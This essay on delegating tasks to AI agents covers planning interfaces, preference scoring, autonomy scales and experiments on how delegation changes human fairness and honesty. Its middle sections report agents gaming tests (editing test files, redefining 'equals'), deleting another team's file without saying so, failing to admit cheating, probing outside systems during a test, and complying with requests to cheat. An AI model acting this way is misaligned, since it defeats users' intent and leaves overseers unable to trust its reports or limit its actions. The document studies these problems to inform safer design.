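She can do a great deal in step 3 or skip it, because every task in the tree is both an order she can give and a set of ways to carry it out. She can stop at "Airfield Denial" or go down to the altitude for takeoff, and the planner, which uses the same tree, can decide whatever she leaves open. How far down the menus she goes determines where her delegation falls on Falcone and Castelfranchi's range from closed to open. Miller reports that as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

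Instructions can be only so loose or so detailed. The planner needs a minimum of information, and the designers reserved some choices for people, including the target, even where software could have made them. A complete plan, however, would be useless. Miller and colleagues imagine one that sets an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 1:42 p.m. Nobody can know that setting until a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it, so a plan could be complete only as a record of a mission already flown.

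A travel-booking system built this way might have a play called "business trip," with a flight out, a hotel, a flight home and an optional rental car. The traveler would have to supply a city and a date. She could then press "Finish Plan" or choose her own seat first. She would see from the blanks on the screen which choices she had left to the software, whereas a sentence typed to an AI agent has no visible blanks.

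Playbook was a proof of concept when Miller described it, and his group had not yet rigorously tested whether it improved people's performance. He also warned that delegation can create more work than it saves, as it can with a poorly trained subordinate.

### Scoring outcomes in advance

Sometimes a supervisor has no specific plan or goal and has to give instructions long before anyone knows what will come up. Miller's group worked on one such problem, deciding which messages get priority on a crowded battlefield network. Commanders couldn't rule on each request as it arrived, so they wrote policies beforehand. One rule might give any request for weather information a value of 0.2. A narrower rule might give 0.8 to weather requests from a reconnaissance team that wants data from a certain satellite. The software checked the rules in order, usually from most to least specific, and gave the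 request the value set by the first rule that matched.

The system could also combine the policies of several ranks. In Miller's example, a commander gives a request 0.9. His superior has chosen to override him and gives it 0.5, which replaces the 0.9. The next officer up has chosen to average and gives it 0.7, so the final value is 0.6. A similar system could combine a company's travel rules with an employee's own preferences in the same way.

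A policy can also compare possible outcomes by their total points. Suppose the traveler gives 5 points for arriving before noon and 3 for a nonstop flight, and subtracts 2 for each $100 above $300. Her agent finds two flights that arrive at 11.

| | $500 nonstop | $300 one-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives before noon | +5 | +5 |
| Nonstop | +3 | 0 |
| Price above $300 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

The agent books the one-stop flight. Her points also imply a dollar value for each preference, whether or not she thought of them that way. At 2 points per $100, flying nonstop is worth $150 to her and arriving before noon is worth $250. The agent would have booked the nonstop flight if it had cost less than $450.

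Now suppose she is going to Los Angeles only for a one o'clock meeting, which she didn't mention, and the one-stop has a 40-minute connection. If she misses the connection, she will land at five. A careful agent might allow for this risk. If the chance of missing the connection is one in ten, the one-stop scores 5 points nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 4.5. That still beats 4 for the nonstop, even if the nonstop is certain to be on time. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the policy treats missing the meeting as a $250 loss, when it would waste her whole trip.

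She could fix this by raising the value of arriving before noon to 50 points. The nonstop would then score 49 and the one-stop an average of 45. But if she kept the same policy for her next trip, a vacation, the agent would pay up to $2,500 extra to keep her from landing at 12:10. The right value depends on why she is traveling, and a policy she writes once for many trips can't account for that unless she thinks to add a rule for it.

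### What instructions leave out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't say what each party should do in every possible situation, and they have models of how much discretion to allow in the gaps. Earlier AI alignment research compared instructions to AI systems with such contracts, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. A complete contract for an AI system would specify the best action and its reward in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because there are too many situations to list and people can't turn everything they value into a formula.

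Contracts between people work even when they are incomplete, because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. If a client asks for the cheapest room in Los Angeles, a human travel agent knows that she wants a door that locks. The comparison suggests that adding more rules will help only up to a point, and that a machine also needs some understanding of the conventions that fill the gaps for people.

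Miller calls these shared conventions a "backplane." A football captain who calls a Hail Mary doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot the other team, and the rule book generally doesn't mention guns either. Miller wants machines to check their orders against the backplane and query any that conflict with it. His example is a subordinate who answers, "I can do that but I may not come back." Some machines already have a small part of the backplane, such as drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal. But because the backplane is unstated, a supervisor can easily be wrong about what it includes.

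Today's language models have absorbed far more human convention than the software Miller was writing about, but agents built on them still tend to guess when an instruction has a gap. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how exactly they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 56 to 68 percent of the runs where they acted, depending on the model and the software running it.

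Naming the target made the biggest difference. When the instruction identified it uniquely, agents were correct and stayed within bounds in 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one," which fit several candidates, the figure fell to 9 percent. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering the figure from 51 to 29 percent. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread through shared or live systems (64 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

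Ji and colleagues turned off requests for confirmation and tested mostly small models, so someone who uses a leading model and checks its actions should see fewer mistakes. The pattern is still a useful warning. "Book my usual hotel" is a risky instruction if the traveler has stayed at three, and the agent may be no more likely to ask which one when the room is nonrefundable than when it is refundable.

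### Meeting the letter of a task

An agent may misjudge what a person meant. Agents also sometimes meet the stated test of success in a way that defeats the test's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking, specification gaming or cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

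The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The results varied greatly between models.

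| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the uncertainty ranges are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so an instruction that is fairly safe to give one model can be reckless to give another.

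Training probably explains much of the gap. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that reinforcement learning meant to improve a model's reasoning substantially increased the behavior. All the models tested did it at meaningful rates in most of the eight settings, five of which did not involve programming.

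A supervisor can't count on an agent to admit to cheating. In 2014 Miller wrote that machines had so far never tried to mislead a supervisor about whether they were following instructions. When AISI's researchers later asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI doesn't say that today's models intend to mislead anyone.

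The problem can get worse when agents work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. A traveler whose agent passes the hotel search to a second agent may therefore need to worry about what the second learns from the first.

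Tests designed to catch cheating may give a distorted picture of everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labeled 43 percent as overeagerness and 17 percent as destructive actions, but only 6 percent as reward hacking. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in almost four out of five complaints. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people can only report what they notice, so successful cheating is probably undercounted. Still, many users seem to have trouble mainly with agents doing too much.

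### Limits, failures and changes of plan

In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. Under any of Miller's first four kinds of instruction, the model would have been required to stop and report that it couldn't do the task.

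Agents are more likely to stop and refer a problem to a person if they have an explicit way to do so. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden, and others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. When the researchers let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 percent. The option reduced performance on ordinary tasks only a little, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the option has few enough drawbacks to be worth trying on their successors.

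The wording of instructions also matters. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under a loose prompt to 1 percent under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. But o3 still cheated a third of the time under the strict prompt, so important limits shouldn't depend on wording alone. Zhong and colleagues also tried enforcing a limit by making the test files read-only. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent other methods, such as redefining "equals." Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at legitimate tasks. For the traveler, an enforced limit could be a payment card that declines any charge over $600.

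The user and the agent also have to understand a limit the same way. "Monday" could be the day she leaves or the day she arrives, and her $600 might or might not include the hotel. Playbook avoided much of this confusion because each click on the map filled a labeled slot, such as "target" or "home base." An agent that takes requests in plain English can create similar slots by showing her a short form before it pays, with the arrival date, the total price and what the price covers. Ji and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation forms for actions that are irreversible or have broad effects.

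They also recommend giving agents a built-in tool for asking questions. One model in their study asked for clarification in 32 percent of runs with its maker's software, but in only 11 percent with another company's. They suspect the maker's software made asking easier, though they didn't test this directly.

Circumstances can also change after the agent starts work. Miller wanted real-time versions of Playbook to monitor a mission and report when an equipment failure or a headwind made the plan unlikely to succeed. Too many reports would defeat the purpose of delegating. He points to anesthesiologists who supervise several people at once. They review each plan at the start and hear occasional updates, and only a significant departure from the plan interrupts them. By that standard, the agent should interrupt the traveler's lunch if the last flight that arrives before noon sells out, but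 it can report a $10 fare increase later.

The traveler will learn of some changes before the agent does. If her client moves the meeting to Tuesday, the airline's website won't show it, and the agent will keep looking for a Monday flight. She needs a way to change her instructions while the agent is working, and the agent needs to check for new ones just before it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

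## How choosing in advance changes what people choose

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still do something its user would not have done herself, because people don't always choose the same way in advance as they do at the time. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) explain how acting through an agent could make people either less fair or more fair. People treat others less fairly when they seem distant, and an agent adds distance. But someone who writes rules for an agent has to think about every situation that could come up, including how it looks to the other side, and that may bring norms such as fairness to mind.

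### Fairness and cooperation

One of their tests was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People who made proposals through an agent offered more than people who dealt with the other player directly, and people who responded through an agent rejected more unfair offers. In a longer negotiation with an opponent who always made unfair offers, those using an agent were less likely to reach a deal.

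"Fairer" here partly means stricter, and stricter instructions can exclude options people would have accepted. A traveler who tells her agent in advance never to accept a hotel with a resort fee may lose a room she would have reluctantly taken.

In the most informative condition, participants had no agent and decided in advance how they would answer each possible offer. They too rejected unfair offers more often than people who responded on the spot. Deciding in advance therefore seems to matter more than having an agent, at least for this effect.

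De Melo and his colleagues then studied cooperation in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does worse if all are selfish. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played with three other people. When their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off for the environment. Half chose at each of ten stops, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish they had rated themselves.

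Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes the researchers' five experiments, which involved 1,225 volunteers in all. The second supported their explanation that programming makes the selfish short-term reward less prominent in a person's mind. In the third, people could reprogram the car during the game and still cooperated more. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs according to how the other players behaved. The fifth used an abstract dilemma without cars, and the effect still appeared. Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that acting through someone else makes people more selfish.

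*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, which compares Chinese participants with those in Western studies, also found more cooperation among people who programmed a car in advance. When the car came with a default setting that people could change, a more cooperative default led to more cooperative final choices. This matters because, as de Melo and his colleagues point out, manufacturers and governments may influence how real cars behave. An owner who only adjusts a default has not thought through the situations for herself, and her apparent generosity may reflect the manufacturer's choices rather than her own.

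Automation can also make drivers less considerate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), people drove small robotic cars over the internet, and autonomous safety systems weakened the ordinary norms of reciprocity between them. These drivers left the coordination to the machine, whereas de Melo's participants had to decide what the machine should do, so the benefit of choosing in advance may depend on making people think the choice through.

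### Sharing a collective risk

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units of money and gives 0, 2 or 4 to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, the players keep whatever they haven't given away. If it falls short, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose everything. Giving 2 every round is a fair share, since the group reaches the target exactly if all six players do so.

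Some groups played the game themselves. In others, each person picked one of five agents, which the researchers labeled only with letters to avoid suggesting that any was fairer. Three agents each gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). A fourth gave only when the other players had put in 10 or less in the previous round, to make up for them, and the fifth gave only when they had put in 10 or more, to reward them. In a third version, people configured their own agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and what it would give when the others' total was above, equal to or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game began.

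| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people directly | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents picked from the five | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that people configured | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Picking and configuring produced nearly the same success rate, but people ended up with different agents. Those who picked from the list chose the most generous agent and the rewarding one more often than a model based on direct play predicted, and less often chose the agent that never gave. Those who configured an agent mostly made it give 2 every round (31 percent) or make up for other players (41 percent). Only 10 percent built one that rewarded others for giving. Most people in both versions said they would rather play for themselves next time, but more of those who configured an agent were willing to delegate again, perhaps because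 they trusted an agent more when they had set its rules.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agent works as a commitment device, an arrangement that keeps people to a plan they might otherwise abandon. A player who sees someone else give nothing may get angry and stop giving, but an agent does only what its settings allow. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that delegating helps is weak. Even when the two kinds of delegating groups are combined, chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favor about one time in six. The groups that played directly also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not assigned people at random to play directly or delegate.

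Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, with 460 people in groups of four, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). They cut the target to 80 and the risk of losing everything to 50 percent. They also added an unannounced second game and let participants reprogram their agents before it.

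Delegating groups reached the target less often. In the first game, 42 of 71 succeeded, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played directly. The difference came mainly from a version in which players could give any whole amount from 0 to 4, where 91 percent of direct groups but only about half of delegating groups succeeded. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates were similar, but delegating groups gave more. They averaged 92 in the first game, overshooting the target, and 80 in the second.

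If group totals are spread evenly around an average of 80, half the groups fall short of the target. People playing directly could watch the account and add a little near the end, but people with agents were bound by the settings their group's members had chosen in advance, so a group could miss the target even if its members intended to reach it. Contributions within delegating groups were also more unequal.

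But delegation may have helped people recover from failure. Those whose agents had failed raised their contributions in the second game, while groups that had failed in direct play tended to give less than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people programming an agent are in a "cold" state, with time to deliberate, while direct players react in a "hot" one. However, only seven direct groups failed the first game, so the comparison is weak. Giving up was also a reasonable choice in this version. A player who gives nothing to a failing group keeps 40 half the time, or 20 on average, which is what she would keep after paying her fair share in a successful group.

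### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also make people more dishonest, although in the results above it seemed to do no harm or even to improve their behaviour. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, and the effect depended heavily on how people gave their instructions. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

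In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three interfaces to tell a simple program how to report them. The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and the results were nearly identical.

| How the person reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 3, report 3" | About 75% |
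| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, a person has to write something like "if 1, report 6." With the dial, she can ask for profit without specifying a false report. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without seeing themselves that way. The traveler could do something similar by telling her agent to get a refund on a ticket she no longer wants. If the agent falsely tells the airline that she is ill, she gets her money back without having lied or asked anyone to lie.

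The 15 percent figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. Some people may also have seen a middle position as a sensible compromise between the two goals the experimenter had offered. But the pattern was the same when the researchers instead measured how much the reports exceeded the rolls, and people using the examples or the dial were also more likely to ask for the maximum.

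About half of people delegated whichever interface they got, though Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the interface was vague. People did not, then, seek out the vaguer interfaces in order to cheat. A company that gives its staff a dial may therefore get more cheating from people who weren't looking for a chance to cheat.

In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine in plain English, the way most people now instruct AI agents. By their own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the one for the dial. Plain English can be as vague as a dial, but most participants evidently didn't use it that way. Independent raters thought 40 percent of the instructions asked for cheating, which suggests that some writers hinted at cheating without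 admitting it, perhaps even to themselves. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

The larger difference was in how human and AI agents responded. The researchers paid 975 people to carry out the instructions and gave the same instructions to language models. Both almost always obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the humans refused, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 percent.

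A fourth study used taxes instead of die rolls. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines, which they wanted to declare 83 percent of the income on average, compared with 85 percent for human agents. The models complied less often with requests to cheat on taxes than on die rolls, but still complied with about 60 percent of requests to declare nothing.

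Warnings helped if they were specific enough. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had little effect on most of the models. The most effective message prohibited misreporting die rolls under any circumstances, and it worked best at the end of the user's instructions. Such specific warnings are hard to scale because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of what a current agent would do. The findings about what people ask for should last longer because they depend on the interface and the person.

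### Why the results differ

People who decide in advance are less exposed to the temptations of the moment and more likely to follow a general principle. People who give vague instructions can benefit from conduct they never had to spell out. Most of the experiments fit these two explanations. Participants who programmed a car had to say whether to turn on the air conditioning, and those who configured an agent had to enter a 0 if they wanted it to give nothing, so both groups decided in advance but had to be explicit. Participants who used the dial also decided in advance, but they could leave their instructions vague, and honesty fell sharply.

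Honesty was 95 percent among people who reported their own die rolls but 75 percent among those who wrote explicit rules for reporting them. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. The rule writers chose in advance and had to state every lie, so they should have been at least as honest. Perhaps it is easier to write a lie once as a rule than to tell it repeatedly. It may also matter that 95 percent left almost no room for improvement, so any effect of delegating was likely to lower honesty.

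The incentives also differed. In the 2022 collective-risk game, a player whose group failed had a 90 percent chance of losing everything, so choosing a generous agent partly protected her own money. Nobody in the die-roll game lost anything by cheating. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its record of past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. In both experiments, people may have chosen the agent they thought would serve them well.

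An experiment could separate these explanations by varying timing and vagueness independently. Some people would report die rolls as they happened, others would write all their reports in advance with no machine involved, and others would set a dial. The car game could also have a dial, running from "comfort" to "environment." If timing matters most, people who wrote their reports in advance should be more honest than those with a dial and at least as honest as those reporting on the spot.

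Two papers build on the dishonesty findings without rerunning the experiments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for research on mechanisms, either in an agent's design or in controls on it as it runs, that would reduce deception while keeping the benefits of delegation. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people choosing AI agents to deal with one another, and assumes that delegating does not change people's moral preferences. Their behavior can still change in this model, because the available agents affect what people can do and how others respond. If that is right, the same people could behave very differently in a market with only scrupulous agents than in one with a few unscrupulous ones.

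### Longer tasks and second thoughts

All of these tasks were short, and the participants could list in advance nearly everything that might happen. A die has six faces, and a car's air conditioning is either on or off. De Melo and his colleagues think programming makes people fairer because they have to consider all the possibilities. A traveler whose agent will spend an afternoon dealing with airlines and hotels can't consider them all, and she may not think about the airline's point of view.

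The experiments let people revise their instructions only in simple ways. People could reprogram their cars during one of the games, and Terrucha's participants could change their agents between games, but in neither case did the agent ask about a particular act. Suppose the traveler's agent asks, "Should I tell the airline you were ill?" The question turns her vague request into an explicit choice, and if Köbis and colleagues are right about why people cheat, she should be more likely to say no. She would also be choosing in the moment, with the refund in front of her.

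Repeated use could also change the effect. The first time an agent lies to an airline for a user, she may not have expected it. If she sees the message it sent and gives the same instruction next month, she knows what she is asking for. She might then tell it to be truthful, or she might stop reading its messages.

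## Scales of autonomy and what they measure

A traveler who uses an agent can choose how much discretion to give it and whether to keep the right to stop it. Engineers have spent decades trying to rank such arrangements so that a designer could state how autonomous a system is without describing it from scratch. They disagree about what the ranking should measure, and some want to abandon it.

### Ten levels

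The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan reworded it in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints that version. In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
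3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The numbers only rank the levels, and what separates one level from the next changes along the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if she does nothing, and levels 7 and up in what she is told afterwards.

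The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a lot when the user is not watching. Suppose an agent finds a good fare while she is at lunch with her phone in her bag. At level 5, it waits for her approval and may lose the fare. At level 6, it gives her ten minutes to veto the purchase, then buys the ticket. Above level 6, she has no say in the purchase, and a report helps only if she can still cancel or if she learns something for next time.

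*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) observes that the scale describes how much authority the machine has but reveals little about the job. A thermostat and an agent that does all of a company's purchasing could both be at level 10.

### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem in 2000 by dividing a job into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation. The ten levels above describe the last two stages.

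The stages of booking a flight are fetching fares, comparing them, choosing a flight and buying the ticket. Suppose one site lists 400 flights in no particular order, and another sorts them by price and flags tight connections. Both are at level 2 on the original scale because they offer every option. The stage model distinguishes them because the second site does more of the analysis.

It also helps locate mistakes. The agent that never looked at Sunday flights went wrong while gathering information. If it had then shown the traveler every Monday flight and let her choose, she would have had full control of the decision and still missed the cheaper fare.

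Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided the work in a similar way in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They objected to giving each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Their taxonomy includes levels in between, which they hoped would keep operators involved enough to notice when something went wrong.

Miller thinks the four stages are an improvement but still too coarse, because each one covers several tasks. An operator learns less from being told that automation of information gathering is "high" than from being told that the software decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions.

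### Task, authority and resources

Miller replaces the single scale with three dimensions, which he illustrates with a trip to Los Angeles. One is abstraction, meaning how high the task is in a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. Someone who can tell a subordinate "Get me to LAX on Monday" has delegated more than someone who has to name the booking site, ask for a nonstop flight and specify the car and hotel.

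Another dimension is authority. A subordinate who hands over a complete itinerary with tickets has more authority than one who needs approval for each decision. The last dimension is resources, which he calls aggregation. A subordinate who can spend $5,000 of the company's credit without asking has more autonomy than one who has to ask about anything over $100.

He then divides authority into seven grades.

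| Grade | What the subordinate may do | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act, with no duty to report | The agent books the trip and sends no message |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report | It books the trip and sends her the itinerary |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | It will book in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| Approval | Make a plan, then wait for permission to carry it out | It shows her an itinerary and books if she agrees |
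| Recommend | Suggest plans, while the supervisor decides and chooses who acts | It suggests three flights and she books one |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's own work and comment on it | It warns her that the flight she picked lands too late |
| None | Nothing | She does everything herself |

Most of these grades have a rough counterpart among the ten levels. Inform is level 7, Override is close to level 6, and Approval is level 5. Monitor has no counterpart because it has the person start, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's computer always starts by offering options. ExtendAI, the investment assistant that commented on plans its users had already written, has Monitor authority. On the older scale it would have to go between no help and a full set of options, neither of which describes it.

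Software can have separate levels of authority over tasks and resources, and its authority can vary from one subtask to the next. Miller imagines a surveillance flight on which the software needs approval to launch an aircraft, flies it to the target without approval, and only recommends how to photograph the target. The same software might be allowed to use its own company's drone without approval but need approval to use the battalion's.

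Rules or physical limits determine some grades. If the military requires a person to approve every weapon release, software can have at most Approval authority over any task that includes one. But nobody can approve each small movement of a drone's control surfaces, so software must have Full or Inform authority over those.

Miller counts a system as more automated if any one of the dimensions goes up, which works when the others stay the same or also rise. But they can also move in opposite directions. For example, one agent might plan a traveler's whole trip but need approval before booking, while another only picks her seat but does so without asking. The first has the larger task and the second has more authority, so neither is more automated overall. A single ranking would require weighing authority against task size, and the model doesn't provide the weights. That seems right to me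 as a description of delegation, though it makes the model less convenient than a number from 1 to 10.

### Roles for the user

Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Role | How the work is divided | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when she calls on it | She searches for flights, and the agent summarizes the baggage rules |
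| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, and she can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | It looks for flights while she compares hotels |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, asking for her preferences and advice | It asks whether price or arrival time matters more |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to her only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | It picks a flight and asks her to approve the payment |
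| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything, and she can only read its log or shut it off | It books the trip |

To show that designers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, that gets the same request at every level. The user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. If she is a collaborator, the agent tells her about an article behind a paywall and she decides whether to skip it. If she is an approver, the agent asks for her password when it reaches a login screen and ignores other articles it can't open. If she is an observer, it works around obstacles without asking her. The agent also handles the report's format differently depending on her role. It picks bullet points and asks an approver to confirm, but asks a consultant what she wants from the report.

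This partly supports their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Developers can let a weak agent run without supervision, but they can't make it succeed. Capability therefore limits the levels of autonomy at which an agent is useful, and the developer chooses among them.

Feng and colleagues doubt that the top level is worth the risk in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a person's interventions would make it worse.

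### Certificates and assisted evaluation

If autonomy is a design choice, others may want proof of what the developer chose. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company independent of the developer would issue them. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case," evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher, and the issuer would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

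Certificates that state an agent's level of autonomy could help people who combine agents from several developers. A team of only level 1 agents would do nothing, because every agent would be waiting for an operator. A team of level 5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make the team hard to steer or audit.

They also warn that a lower level of autonomy isn't necessarily safer. Some companies' safety rules treat an agent as more dangerous once it can earn money on its own. An agent that can do so only after a user clicks "approve" would fall below that threshold, but its risks would be about the same. A certificate has the same weakness, because it can guarantee that an agent asks for approval but not that anyone considers the request before answering.

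One proposed way to measure an agent's level is an assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, they repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

An agent's autonomy level depends on the target success rate. Suppose an AI travel agent books 70 percent of test trips acceptably on its own, 85 percent with approvals, and 95 percent when it can also consult the user. It is at level 5 if the target is 60 percent, level 4 if the target is 80 percent, and level 3 if the target is 90 percent.

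A more serious problem is that this procedure makes the level depend on capability again. A better model would reach the target with less help and get a higher level, even if the developer hadn't changed when it asks for help. A poor agent that never asks for help could get a low level because it needs so much help to succeed. That error is dangerous in a certificate, since the agent would still act alone in real use. The testers' logs of when the agent asked for help, which Feng and colleagues also want them to keep, would be a better guide than the success rate.

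### Other scales for AI agents

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects definitions and tests of AI agents and treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which systems can be more or less agent-like. The others are interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time. The paper presents the user roles alongside three other scales of autonomy.

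Morris and colleagues (2023) rank systems by the AI's role, from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Two of these words also appear in the scale of user roles, with different meanings. An AI consultant (level 2) responds when a person calls on it, while a user consultant (level 3) advises an agent that runs the project. Morris and colleagues also tie autonomy more closely to capability, since they expect higher levels to become possible as AI improves.

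Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their five levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. The levels measure how much of the work a system does unsupervised, from a single task at level 1 to all of it at level 5. The OECD's four levels depend on whether a person decides, approves, can step in, or has no part.

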